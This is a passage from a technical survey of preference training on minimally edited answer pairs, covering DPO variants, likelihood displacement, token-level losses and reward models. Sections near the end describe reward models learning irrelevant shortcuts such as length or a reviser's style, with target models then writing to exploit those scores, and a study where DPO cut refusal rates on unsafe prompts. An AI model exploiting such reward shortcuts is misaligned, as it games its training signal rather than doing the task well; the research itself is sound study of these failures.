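The gains most likely came from the contrast between the preferred answers and the edited ones, rather than from seeing more good answers. SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered every score in the table. For LLaVA, those answers weren't new, since they came from its own training data.

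A second control compared VaPR with two other kinds of pair. Wadhawan and colleagues trained the same models for the same number of steps on 10,000 VaPR pairs, on POVID's 17,000 edited pairs, and on pairs made by SIMA's method. In that method, the target model writes two answers to each question and judges them itself. These are the averages of the ten scores:

| Pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
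|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 62.9 |
| SIMA's method, same questions as VaPR | 44.0 | 62.4 |
| POVID | 44.2 | 62.7 |
| VaPR | 45.5 | 63.7 |

About a fifth of the SIMA pairs contained two identical answers, and the model ranked the pairs correctly only about half the time, so SIMA was a weak baseline. POVID is a better one. LLaVA soon ranked all of POVID's training pairs correctly but learned to rank VaPR's more gradually, which fits the idea that the answers in POVID's pairs could be told apart by their style. But the two datasets also differ in their questions, editors and mixtures of tasks. Nobody gave GPT-4o the same questions and asked for larger edits, which would have isolated the effect of edit size.

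The strength of the editor mattered little. Wadhawan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and report that models trained on its edits reached 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's. That figure makes the two editors look closer than they were, because LLaVA reaches 96% with no preference training at all. Qwen3-32B's edits probably produced most of the gain that GPT-4o's did, but not necessarily all of it.

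Another way to make a model rely on the image is to alter the image instead of the answer. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues cover an important object in stages and train the model to assign the correct answer a lower probability as the object disappears. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned absent objects in 49.7% of its answers before training, 42.3% after DPO on pairs of answers, and 24.3% after training that added the altered images and an extra loss term. But the answer pairs came from ordinary comparisons, not edits, so the result doesn't show whether altered images would also work better than edited answers.

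### Summaries that must match a document

Researchers working with documents first used rules to create errors. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained FactCC, a model that checks whether a summary sentence agrees with its source. To make the training data, they took sentences from news articles and swapped their names, numbers or pronouns, or negated them. Because the original sentences came from the articles, they were certain to be consistent with them. Such rules can change the dose of a drug, but they can't determine which missing detail would put a patient at risk.

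Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, used language models to make that kind of judgement. Their target models summarised hospital notes as instructions for patients going home. Doctors' own corrections would be ideal training data, but privacy rules make them hard to collect, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imitated them in two directions:

- In adversarial edits, the editor lowered the factuality of a reference summary by adding unimportant or invented material or leaving out something important.
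- In improvement edits, the editor raised the factuality of a small model's summary by using the hospital note to add what was missing and remove what didn't belong.

In both cases, the editor first listed what to add and omit, then made those changes. An earlier paper from the project, *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023), used only the first direction, with ChatGPT as the editor.

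A doctor and two medical students checked a sample of ten summaries. Lowering factuality was much easier than raising it. The annotators preferred the damaged summary in only 7% of judgements, but they also preferred the supposedly improved summary in only 27% of judgements when GPT-4 was the editor and 33% when GPT-3.5 was. If those figures held for the whole dataset, most labels on the improvement edits would mark the wrong summary as better.

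The lists of changes suggest why. When GPT-4 tried to improve a summary, about half of its additions made the summary more factual, but only 12% of its deletions did. When it tried to damage a summary, 72% of its deletions did so. It could find useful facts in the note and add or omit them, but it was poor at spotting false statements in a summary, which is the main skill a reviser needs.

Mishra and colleagues then trained GPT-2, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, on both kinds of pair. They used DPO and SALT, a loss that treats changed and unchanged words separately. GPT-4 made all the edits in this table and also scored factuality. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording with the reference summary, and the next column measures overlap in medical terms. For the last column, two medical students compared 50 summaries with those from a model trained only with SFT.

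| Training | ROUGE-L | Medical terms | Factuality | Wins against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.51 | 31.83 | 3.96 | – |
| Factuality lowered, DPO | 37.35 | 34.76 | 4.42 | 78% |
| Factuality raised, DPO | 34.30 | 33.64 | 4.34 | 72% |
| Factuality lowered, SALT | 38.55 | 36.47 | 4.60 | 72% |
| Factuality raised, SALT | 36.95 | 34.35 | 4.48 | 74% |

Both directions of editing helped, and the medical students saw no clear difference between them, since 78% and 72% differ by only three summaries. The adversarial edits scored higher on the automatic measures, but the first two measure similarity to the reference summaries, which were the preferred responses in the adversarial pairs.

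It is hard to explain why the improvement edits succeeded when the annotators had a low opinion of them. Ten summaries may have been too few to judge the labels. GPT-2 may also have benefited from the facts GPT-4 added, even in summaries that were worse overall. SFT on GPT-4's improved summaries would have shown how much of the gain came from these added facts, but Mishra and colleagues don't report such a run. This is less of a concern for the adversarial pairs because their preferred responses are the references, which SFT also uses.

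For Llama 2 7B, GPT-4's adversarial edits raised the factuality score from 6.48 to 6.71 with DPO and to 6.82 with SALT, and the medical students preferred the trained models' summaries 60% and 74% of the time, respectively. The improvement edits left Llama well below its SFT baseline, but this wasn't a fair test of improvement editing because the summaries being improved came from a smaller model instead of from Llama. Dhaipule and colleagues had the same kind of mismatch with corrections of older translations.

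A stronger editor helped here, unlike in VaPR. GPT-2 trained with DPO on adversarial edits won 78% of comparisons when GPT-4 made the edits and 62% when GPT-3.5 did. But GPT-4 also made smaller edits. Its damaged summaries had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.84 with the originals, against 0.52 for GPT-3.5's, so the advantage could come from better errors, closer pairs or both.

### Faulty traces of tool use

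When a model uses tools, an editor can damage the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *SaFeR-ToolKit* for vision-language models that have to decide whether a request is safe. Their "virtual tools" are labelled reasoning steps that the model writes as text, without running any software. Examples are reading the words in an image, judging the user's intent and choosing to refuse. The model writes the list of steps, called a trace, before its final answer.

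Gemini 3 Pro wrote the good traces, then damaged some of them using one of five types of error chosen at random. The examples below are invented and involve a request to set up a fake dating profile for extortion.

| Error | What might happen in the trace |
|---|---|
| Missing step | The model never checks the user's intent |
| Unsuitable tool | It checks the tone of the message instead of the intent |
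| Content that doesn't fit the label | A step labelled as an intent check describes the colours in the image |
| False content | The model reports words that aren't in the image |
| Broken chain | One step finds the request criminal, and the next treats it as harmless |

Only the false content requires a comparison with the image. A reader could find the others from the request and the trace.

Xu and colleagues used the 3,000 damaged traces that Gemini produced this way to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write bad traces. They then sampled the rejected responses for 18,654 pairs from this smaller model, rather than using any of Gemini's traces directly. The smaller model was given the request and the image but not the good trace. Although Gemini's traces were adversarial edits, the pairs used for DPO are not, because only the shared prompt keeps the two traces in a pair alike.

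This approach takes little compute, and Xu and colleagues argue that it produces mistakes closer to those of the target models, which belong to the same family. But it gives up the main advantage of editing. Gemini wrote all the preferred traces and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected ones, so a target model can lower its loss by learning to tell the two models' writing apart.

Xu and colleagues trained their models with SFT on 6,000 examples, then DPO, then GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. GPT-5-mini scored the models' responses on five safety benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage of responses with the top score for safety, helpfulness and reasoning.

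| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 / 45.0 / 5.0 | 53.2 / 52.9 / 19.3 |
| SFT | 65.9 / 50.4 / 58.0 | 73.2 / 61.6 / 66.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 70.8 / 58.0 / 64.6 | 77.0 / 73.2 / 77.9 |
| SFT and GRPO | 81.7 / 65.6 / 76.5 | 84.4 / 76.1 / 81.5 |
| SFT, DPO and GRPO | 84.4 / 71.1 / 78.9 | 86.3 / 80.8 / 85.3 |

DPO improved every score, but most of the safety gain came from the other two stages. Adding DPO before GRPO raised safety by only 2.7 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one, though it raised helpfulness by more.

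Even these gains may not come from the faulty traces, because the DPO stage added three times as many examples as the SFT stage had used, each with a good trace by Gemini. SFT on those good traces would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of contrasting good and faulty traces, as it did for VaPR, but the paper reports no such run. It also doesn't compare the five types of error with each other, or Gemini's direct edits with the smaller model's traces.

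Its ablations instead remove training stages, parts of the GRPO reward and groups of tools. The tool ablations are relevant to whether the model consults the image. After SFT alone, the 3-billion-parameter model got the top safety score 65.9% of the time with all the tools and 64.7% without those that examine the image and the text of the request. Its helpfulness was higher without them, at 53.5% compared with 50.4%. The written steps for examining the input therefore contributed little at that stage, though the model could still see the image when it wrote the remaining steps.

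## Training objectives for responses that differ in a few words

Most of the experiments described so far trained on edited pairs with DPO, and most of the models improved. But DPO can fail badly on such pairs through likelihood displacement, in which training makes the preferred response less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 5. The margin is then 0.3, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.554, but the model is only about one-seventh as likely to write the preferred response as it was before training. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

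### Why close pairs are prone to this

In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the words after the edit. In the Apollo pair in which the rejected answer has 1968 instead of 1969, the target model might give "Michael" a probability of 0.9 after the right year and 0.8 after the wrong one. Because the two contexts are so alike, a change in the weights will probably move the score of "Michael" by a similar amount in both.

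Raising a token's score by a small amount $d$ raises its log-probability by $(1-p)d$, where $p$ is its current probability. "Michael" has probability 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.8 in the rejected one, so raising its score would add $0.1d$ to the preferred response's log-probability and $0.2d$ to the rejected one's, which narrows the margin. DPO therefore lowers the score of the right name to widen the margin. It does the same to every later word that the model predicts more confidently after the correct text, as is usually the case after SFT. If the edit comes early in a long response, many correct words each lose a little probability, and their combined loss can outweigh the gain at the edit.

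DPO also keeps giving such pairs a large weight if their margin hardly grows. It multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so the weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO makes strong updates when the margin is low or when both responses have low probability, and that close pairs may meet both conditions. Wrongly labelled pairs tend to have low margins too, so the paper proposes weaker updates for pairs with uncertain labels.

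### What predicts the fall

The preferred response can lose probability even when no text follows the edited words. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO, using a single prompt in each run. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was one token long. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred response's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

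| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The fall in the third row is harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer. In the first two rows, training a model to prefer one way of disagreeing over another made it more likely to agree.

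Where the two responses differ, DPO raises the preferred token's score and lowers the rejected token's. The network can't change these scores independently. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by multiplying this list by the token's own list, number by number, and adding up the products. A training step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

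Suppose each list held only one number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is 0.5. Moving the hidden embedding by 0.5 changes the score of "Never" by −0.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. (This sketch leaves out the changes that training makes to the tokens' own lists.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a predictor called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

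$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. If the two sums have the same magnitude, the score is at most zero, and equals zero when they are identical. A small edit that barely changes the embeddings therefore gives a score near the top of that range.

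To test the score, they trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different levels of CHES. The higher a set's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, with no exceptions. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor, and the preferred responses gained probability at almost every level of it. But these pairs were sampled rather than edited, so the test is weak evidence about pairs that differ by one deliberately chosen word. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Improvement edits that only delete text also leave the rejected response longer, so they might be riskier than edits that add text.

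Training a model to prefer refusals with DPO can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then trained it to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, had the same effect.

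Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs with clearly distinct responses, which sounds like advice against minimal editing.

Razin and colleagues' results and Huang and Goyal's DCRM score both count against close pairs with no clear difference in quality. DCRM favours close pairs, but it is zero when the two responses are equally good, and most of the harmful pairs in Razin and colleagues' study contained two answers of the same kind. Neither study used edited pairs, so it remains unclear what happens when two responses are close in wording but one is plainly wrong. Razin and colleagues also suspect that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following.

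CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO on pairs built from their stepwise edits could lead to "catastrophic degeneration", but they give no figures and don't establish the cause. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since each step changed only one marked fault in a long answer. Chaining the edits may have made it worse, because every intermediate version is the preferred response in one pair and the rejected response in another. Razin and colleagues' analysis shows that a preferred response loses more probability when it is also the rejected response in another pair.

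### Holding up the preferred response

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that applies whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was before training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -h(y_w))\,\big]\Big)$$

As before, $h$ is the change in a response's log-probability, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 5, the opening example has a loss of 1.103, above the starting value of 0.693. The loss can still drop below its starting value when the preferred response's log-probability falls, but only if the rejected response's log-probability falls more than $1+\lambda$ times as far, which is six times here. Once the preferred response is back at its original probability, the loss is the same as in plain DPO.

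While the penalty applies, the terms for the words before the edit no longer cancel, and training raises those words' probability in the preferred response. This helps if the model gives too little probability to a correct word that both responses share. But $h$ sums over the whole response, so gains on some words can offset losses on others.

*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model whose developers chose DPO-Positive, and states that this method outperforms DPO, particularly when the edit distance is small. RISE, which trains on miscalculated steps, has a similar safeguard, an SFT term that applies when a preferred response loses probability.

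Both safeguards assume that the preferred response is worth protecting. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* questions this assumption. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and a pair prefers an answer worth 8 to one worth 6, raising the probability of the preferred answer may make the model worse. The paper's two losses therefore move the preferred response in opposite directions. With $r = \beta h$, they are

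$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It weights each update by $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is greatest when $r$ is zero and shrinks as the response's probability moves away from its original value. If the rejected response's probability has fallen a long way and the preferred response's only a little, APO-zero raises the preferred response much more strongly than it lowers the rejected one, whereas DPO always weights the two updates equally.

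APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers the rejected one more. At the first step, its upward and downward pushes on the preferred response cancel, so it pushes down only the rejected response. As the gap between the two grows, the preferred response's probability falls too. In an edited pair, APO-down also lowers the probability of the words before the edit, which the other losses don't change at the start of training.

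The table compares two outcomes with the same gap of 30 between the changes in log-probability. Changes this large are possible in responses of several hundred tokens. The values are calculated with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$. Only values in the same row are comparable.

| Loss | Start | Preferred −20, rejected −50 | Preferred +10, rejected −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
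| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 7.001 | 0.049 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.113 | −0.612 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.833 | −0.222 |

Suppose two training runs widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses by the same amount, but both responses become less likely in the first run, while the preferred response does not become less likely in the second. DPO gives the two outcomes the same loss. DPO-Positive gives the first a much higher loss than the untrained model, while APO-zero only gives it a higher loss than the second. APO-zero may also be slow to raise the probability of a preferred response that has already fallen far, because by then its upward push on that response is weak.

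### Choosing between the APO losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred responses are better than what the target model writes, and APO-down when they are worse.

Their results partly support this rule. A model weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in the off-policy dataset, and APO-down gave the best average score on that dataset for both versions of MixEval-Hard. For pairs of Llama's own answers, they recommend APO-zero, which produced the best single checkpoint on both versions, but APO-down had the higher average on both. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, APO-zero should have been the best choice under the rule, but SFT worked better than any of the contrastive losses.

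The likelihoods on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset help explain why DPO never came first on MixEval-Hard. DPO began like APO-zero, with relatively high likelihoods for both responses, then behaved like APO-down for the rest of training. A developer using DPO therefore doesn't control whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the loss separately for each pair, using a reward model to score the responses. This would suit a dataset in which some edits produce excellent answers and others fix only one of several faults.

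Training on CLAIR's revisions worked best with APO-zero, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' rule predicts because GPT-4-turbo could improve on Llama's answers. Training on them with APO-down made the model worse. CH-Wang and colleagues, however, got their best validation results with APO-down for every kind of edited pair, even though the preferred response in their pairs was also a corrected version of the original. They call APO-down well suited to contrastive data, which is not the condition in the rule.

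Nobody has tested why the two studies differ. One of several possible reasons is that CH-Wang and colleagues first ran SFT on the final corrected answers, after which the preferred responses may no longer have been better than the model's own. This explanation fits the stepwise pairs best, because most of their preferred responses still contain faults. But judges rated the model no higher after SFT than before, which counts against it.

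The editors also differed. CH-Wang and colleagues had the target model revise its own answers, guided by an annotator's marks, so the revisions were probably closer to the model's usual level than GPT-4-turbo's were.

The length of training may also matter. CLAIR's runs made 18 passes over pairs built from 32,000 prompts, so APO-down had much longer to do damage by lowering the probability of shared text than it would have had with 1,303 pairs or fewer. Chance may also have affected the choice of loss, since CH-Wang and colleagues report which loss did best on their validation data but not by how much. Training with each loss on the same edited pairs, with and without SFT beforehand, would settle much of this.

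A study of story rewriting gives some further evidence that a purely relative objective is risky when edits are small. In *DTO*, Girard and Piccardi (2026) trained BART, a 0.4-billion-parameter model, to change a short story's ending as little as possible after one event in the story changes. For example, if the weather changes from good to rainy, the walker ends up with wet clothes instead of allergies. Their loss uses a second, frozen BART model to measure how closely the new ending matches a given text. They tried three rewards: closeness to the human-edited ending, closeness to the edited ending minus closeness to the original one, and the sum of these two rewards.

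On the closeness measure, where higher is better, ordinary likelihood training scored −1.710. The purely relative version scored −1.730, plain closeness −1.683, and the sum −1.695. The best setting of CPO, a preference loss with a likelihood term, scored −1.709. The differences are small, and the training used the same measure as the test, but word overlap with the edited endings showed a similar pattern.

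### Losses that use the position of the edit

The losses described so far all treat a response as a whole. A developer with an edited pair can also work out which words changed and train on those words directly. Yu and colleagues' loss for corrected image descriptions does this within DPO by giving changed tokens more weight. FIGA and SALT, both from 2023, reward or penalise individual tokens without using the DPO formula.

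These methods first align the two texts by finding a small set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) gives an example from medical notes, in which a model wrote "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the corrected note reads "patient doesn't want to take aspirin".

| Model's note | Corrected note | Operation | Effect of training |
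|---|---|---|---|
| patient | patient | Kept | SALT raises it, FIGA ignores it |
| takes | doesn't | Substituted | Lowers "takes", raises "doesn't" |
| one | want | Substituted | Lowers "one", raises "want" |
| – | to | Inserted | Raises "to" |
| – | take | Inserted | Raises "take" |
| aspirin | aspirin | Kept | SALT raises it, FIGA ignores it |
| daily | – | Deleted | Lowers "daily" |

The alignment finds changes in wording, not in meaning. It treats "takes" and "take" as unrelated words, so training lowers the probability of one and raises the probability of the other. It also gives "to" as much weight as "doesn't".

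Let $K$ be the kept tokens, $A$ the tokens added in the corrected text (including substitutes), and $D$ the tokens removed from the original. Let $p_t$ be the probability of token $t$ given the prompt and the words before it in its own text. With $a$, $b$ and $k$ as positive weights, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIGA}} = -a\sum_{t \in A} \log p_t + b\sum_{t \in D} \log p_t$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -k\sum_{t \in K} \log p_t - a\sum_{t \in A} \log p_t - b\sum_{t \in D} \log (1 - p_t)$$

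$K$ covers the kept tokens in both texts, and SALT can weight them separately in each. The equation printed in Yao and colleagues' paper penalizes added words, which contradicts their stated aims and is presumably a mistake. The formula above follows their aims, as does the description by Mishra and colleagues, who used SALT for summaries of hospital notes.

Unlike DPO, both losses raise the probability of the added words regardless of how far the removed words' probability has fallen. FIGA pushes down a removed token's score with a strength proportional to $1-p_t$, so the push grows as the token becomes less likely, and the loss has no lower limit. SALT's push is proportional to $p_t$. At a probability of 0.9, the strengths before weighting are 0.1 for FIGA and 0.9 for SALT; at 0.01, they are 0.99 for FIGA and 0.01 for SALT. SALT therefore concentrates on mistakes the model is likely to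 make, and its push fades as they become unlikely.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that FIGA needed a filter to get the same benefit. They took prompts that Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, had answered poorly and had ChatGPT revise each answer using a good reference answer as a guide. Training on the 17,333 resulting pairs with FIGA raised the model's average over seven measures from 31.7 to 34.9, compared with 32.7 for DPO. Nearly half of the lead over DPO came from one test, TruthfulQA.

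FIGA penalised a removed token only if the model gave it a probability above about 0.55. The table shows the results when Guo and colleagues changed this and other settings.

| Version of FIGA | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 34.9 |
| No penalty on removed tokens | 34.2 |
| Some weight on kept tokens | 33.0 |
| Penalty only on removed tokens the model found less likely | 29.3 |
| Penalty on every removed token | 28.1 |
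| Alpaca-7B before training | 31.7 |

Penalising every removed token made the model much worse than no training, while the filtered penalty added only 0.7 points to the score from training on the added tokens alone. Most of FIGA's benefit therefore came from imitating the added tokens. Selecting these tokens by edit distance also worked better than asking ChatGPT which tokens mattered, which gave an average score of at most 31.6 when no penalty was used.

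Yao and colleagues used edits that doctors and scribes made while checking AI-written notes in their normal work. The training set had only 1,279 examples, from seven physicians, and the models were versions of T5, which is older and much smaller than today's chat models. The researchers report that SALT did better than DPO on these edits.

Continued training on such a narrow set can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so they also mixed in examples from the original training data, treating each existing human summary as if it were an edit of the model's own. Aligning two independently written texts is riskier than aligning an edit with its source, because words may match by chance or differ for no good reason.

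Mishra and colleagues argue that DPO is poorly suited to minimal edits because it rewards many tokens in the preferred summary and penalises the same tokens in the rejected one. This overstates the problem, since the two effects cancel for tokens before the first edit, but they may not cancel for tokens after it.

### Training only on the correction

Later losses, such as TD-DPO and the one by Jiang and colleagues, were again based on DPO but weighted each token according to whether the edit had changed it.

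Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, went furthest in limiting training to the edit. Their target model, Qwen3-32B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and often ignores instructions about how to reason, such as an instruction to reason in Chinese. The method works in a loop:

1. The model starts to answer.
2. An editor, which may be a program or another model, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction, and replaces as little text as possible.
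3. The model continues from the corrected text.
4. The editor looks for the next violation, and the loop repeats until the answer complies or reaches a stopping point.

A correction is less than two tokens long on average. Training raises the probability of the corrected tokens with an ordinary SFT loss. A second term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model on the text between corrections. Because the loss doesn't use a rejected response, training can't reduce it by lowering the probability of the correct tokens, as it can with DPO.

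Yakovleva and colleagues compared an offline version, which trains on a fixed set of corrections, with an online version, which keeps collecting new ones from the model during training. The last column gives accuracy on olympiad mathematics, which the training didn't target.

| Training | Instructions followed | Unseen kinds of instruction followed | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
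| SFT on all of the corrected text | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| SFT on text made with a GPT model | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrections only, offline | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, online | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows are the most informative to compare because both runs used the same text. Training on every token taught the model much less than training on only the few corrected ones, probably because the model had written nearly all the other text itself and had little to learn from it. The two runs also differ in the extra term that holds the model near its original predictions, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole gap. The online version was best on familiar kinds of instruction but much worse than the offline version on unseen ones.

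Each correction also supplies a preference pair, in which the editor's tokens are preferred to the model's after the same text. Both halves of the pair could end at the correction, which would avoid the problem with later words that Pal and colleagues describe. The preferred tokens could still lose probability, as Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments show. Yakovleva and colleagues write down a DPO version of their method but leave the comparison to future work.

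## Edited pairs in reward models, and the shortcuts they can teach

A developer can also train a reward model on edited pairs, then use its scores to train the target model or to choose among several of its answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, give the standard loss, which for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

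where $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. This is the DPO loss with a score in place of $\beta h(y)$.

Reward models need training on small differences. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter reward model a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but the score fell only to 4.47, so the model preferred the correct sentence with a probability barely above 50%. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one. Training on edited pairs penalises this failure, because the loss can't fall much until the model scores the one changed word correctly.

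A reward model might gain more from edited pairs than the target model does, because its job is to compare responses, often several similar ones from the same model. Likelihood displacement is also not a problem for a reward model, because nobody samples text from it. If the scores of both responses drop by 5, their ranking stays the same and no probability moves to a third response.

Liu and colleagues used $h(y)$ as a score and found that, on four preference datasets, DPO models ranked responses better than ordinary reward models trained on the same data, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This is consistent with displacement, which harms the responses a DPO model writes but not its scoring, since a ranking depends only on the difference between two values of $h$. The four datasets also held ordinary comparisons, so the result doesn't show which kind of model learns more from edits.

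### False labels

A label is wrong if an improvement edit introduced an error or an adversarial edit left the answer correct. Judging by the annotators' checks, about 3% of the labels were wrong for VaPR's adversarial edits, compared with 73% for the summaries that Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4 to improve.

To create pairs for RM-Bench, GPT-4o answered 519 factual prompts and then inserted errors into its answers. Annotators kept a prompt only if the original answer was correct and the edited one contained an error. Liu and colleagues give the number of surviving prompts as 183 in one place and 129 in another, and *RM-R1* (2025) also gives 129. About 65% of the pairs failed by the first count and 75% by the second.

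Suppose a reward model can tell which response is truly better, and a random fraction $q$ of the labels are false. Its average loss is lowest when the better response leads by

$$d = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

| False labels | Best lead for the truly better response | Probability of preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 25% | 1.1 | 75% |
| 73% | −1.0 | 27% |

A few random false labels only make the model less confident. But in the last row, the model does best by preferring the worse response. That row matches GPT-4's improved summaries, if ten summaries are a fair sample. The same number of false labels can also do more damage when they repeat one error. If a reviser wrongly believes that Aldrin stayed in orbit, the model will learn that falsehood from every pair about Apollo 11.

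The simplest remedy is to filter the pairs. For a math problem, a program can compare each final answer with the known one and keep the pair only if the preferred answer matches and the rejected one doesn't. For other prompts, a second model can choose the better response, and the filter can drop any pair where that choice differs from the label.

Checking the final answer misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. A second model may make the same mistakes as the editor, and it will also discard good pairs whose differences it can't detect. For example, the reward model that gave the two sentences about the cat nearly equal scores would be unreliable for deciding whether to keep that pair.

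Filtering also doesn't address pairs whose labels are correct but easy to guess, and it can increase their share of the data. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 600 of 1,000 correctly labelled pairs, and the second model favors longer responses. If it approves 95% of those 600 pairs and 70% of the others, the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer rises from 60% to 67%.

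### True labels that a model can guess

A reward model doesn't have to learn why a response is better if something irrelevant gives the answer away. Edited pairs offer at least three such clues:

- **The reviser's style.** When a stronger model revises every preferred response, as in CLAIR, the reward model can learn to recognise that model's phrasing.
- **Length.** Revisers often add explanations, as HelpSteer3's editors did to coding responses.
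- **Awkwardness at the injected error.** A careless program might turn "an eight-day mission" into "an nine-day mission", and the article betrays the edit to a reader who has no idea how long Apollo 11 lasted.

Such a clue also slows the learning of anything else. As with DPO, a pair influences training less as the preferred response's lead grows, so once the clue alone provides a large lead, the pair can teach little about the fact. A target model trained on the resulting scores may then learn to write long answers in the reviser's style.

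A developer can test for these clues with a classifier, much as McAleese and colleagues did for inserted bugs. The developer labels each response as edited or original and trains the classifier to predict the label from a single response, without the prompt. Both responses in a pair go into the same half of the data, either training or test. Accuracy near 50% on the test half is reassuring, while 90% means that something in the text reveals which responses were edited.

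A large classifier may detect edited responses without relying on a shortcut. For example, if it has learned that Apollo 11 landed in 1969, it can detect a changed year because the year is false. A small classifier, or one given only length, punctuation and common words, is a better test for irrelevant clues. Even if the classifier can't detect the edits, the pairs may still teach a shortcut. If answers run from 50 to 1,000 words and the reviser always adds ten, the length of a single response gives almost no indication of whether it was edited, but a reward model could rank every pair correctly by scoring the longer response higher. The developer should therefore also count how often the preferred response is longer.

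A partial fix is to have the same editor improve half the responses and damage the other half. The edited response is then the preferred one in half the pairs, so the editor's style no longer predicts the label. Length may still predict it, because improvements tend to add text and damage often removes it.

### Crome: edits in both directions, and ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. The method combines edits that improve or damage an answer with pairs in which neither answer is preferred. It starts from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists qualities that matter, such as accuracy and clarity. It then improves the rejected answer or damages the preferred one, changing one quality at a time while trying to leave the rest unchanged. Each original pair yields about ten edited pairs.

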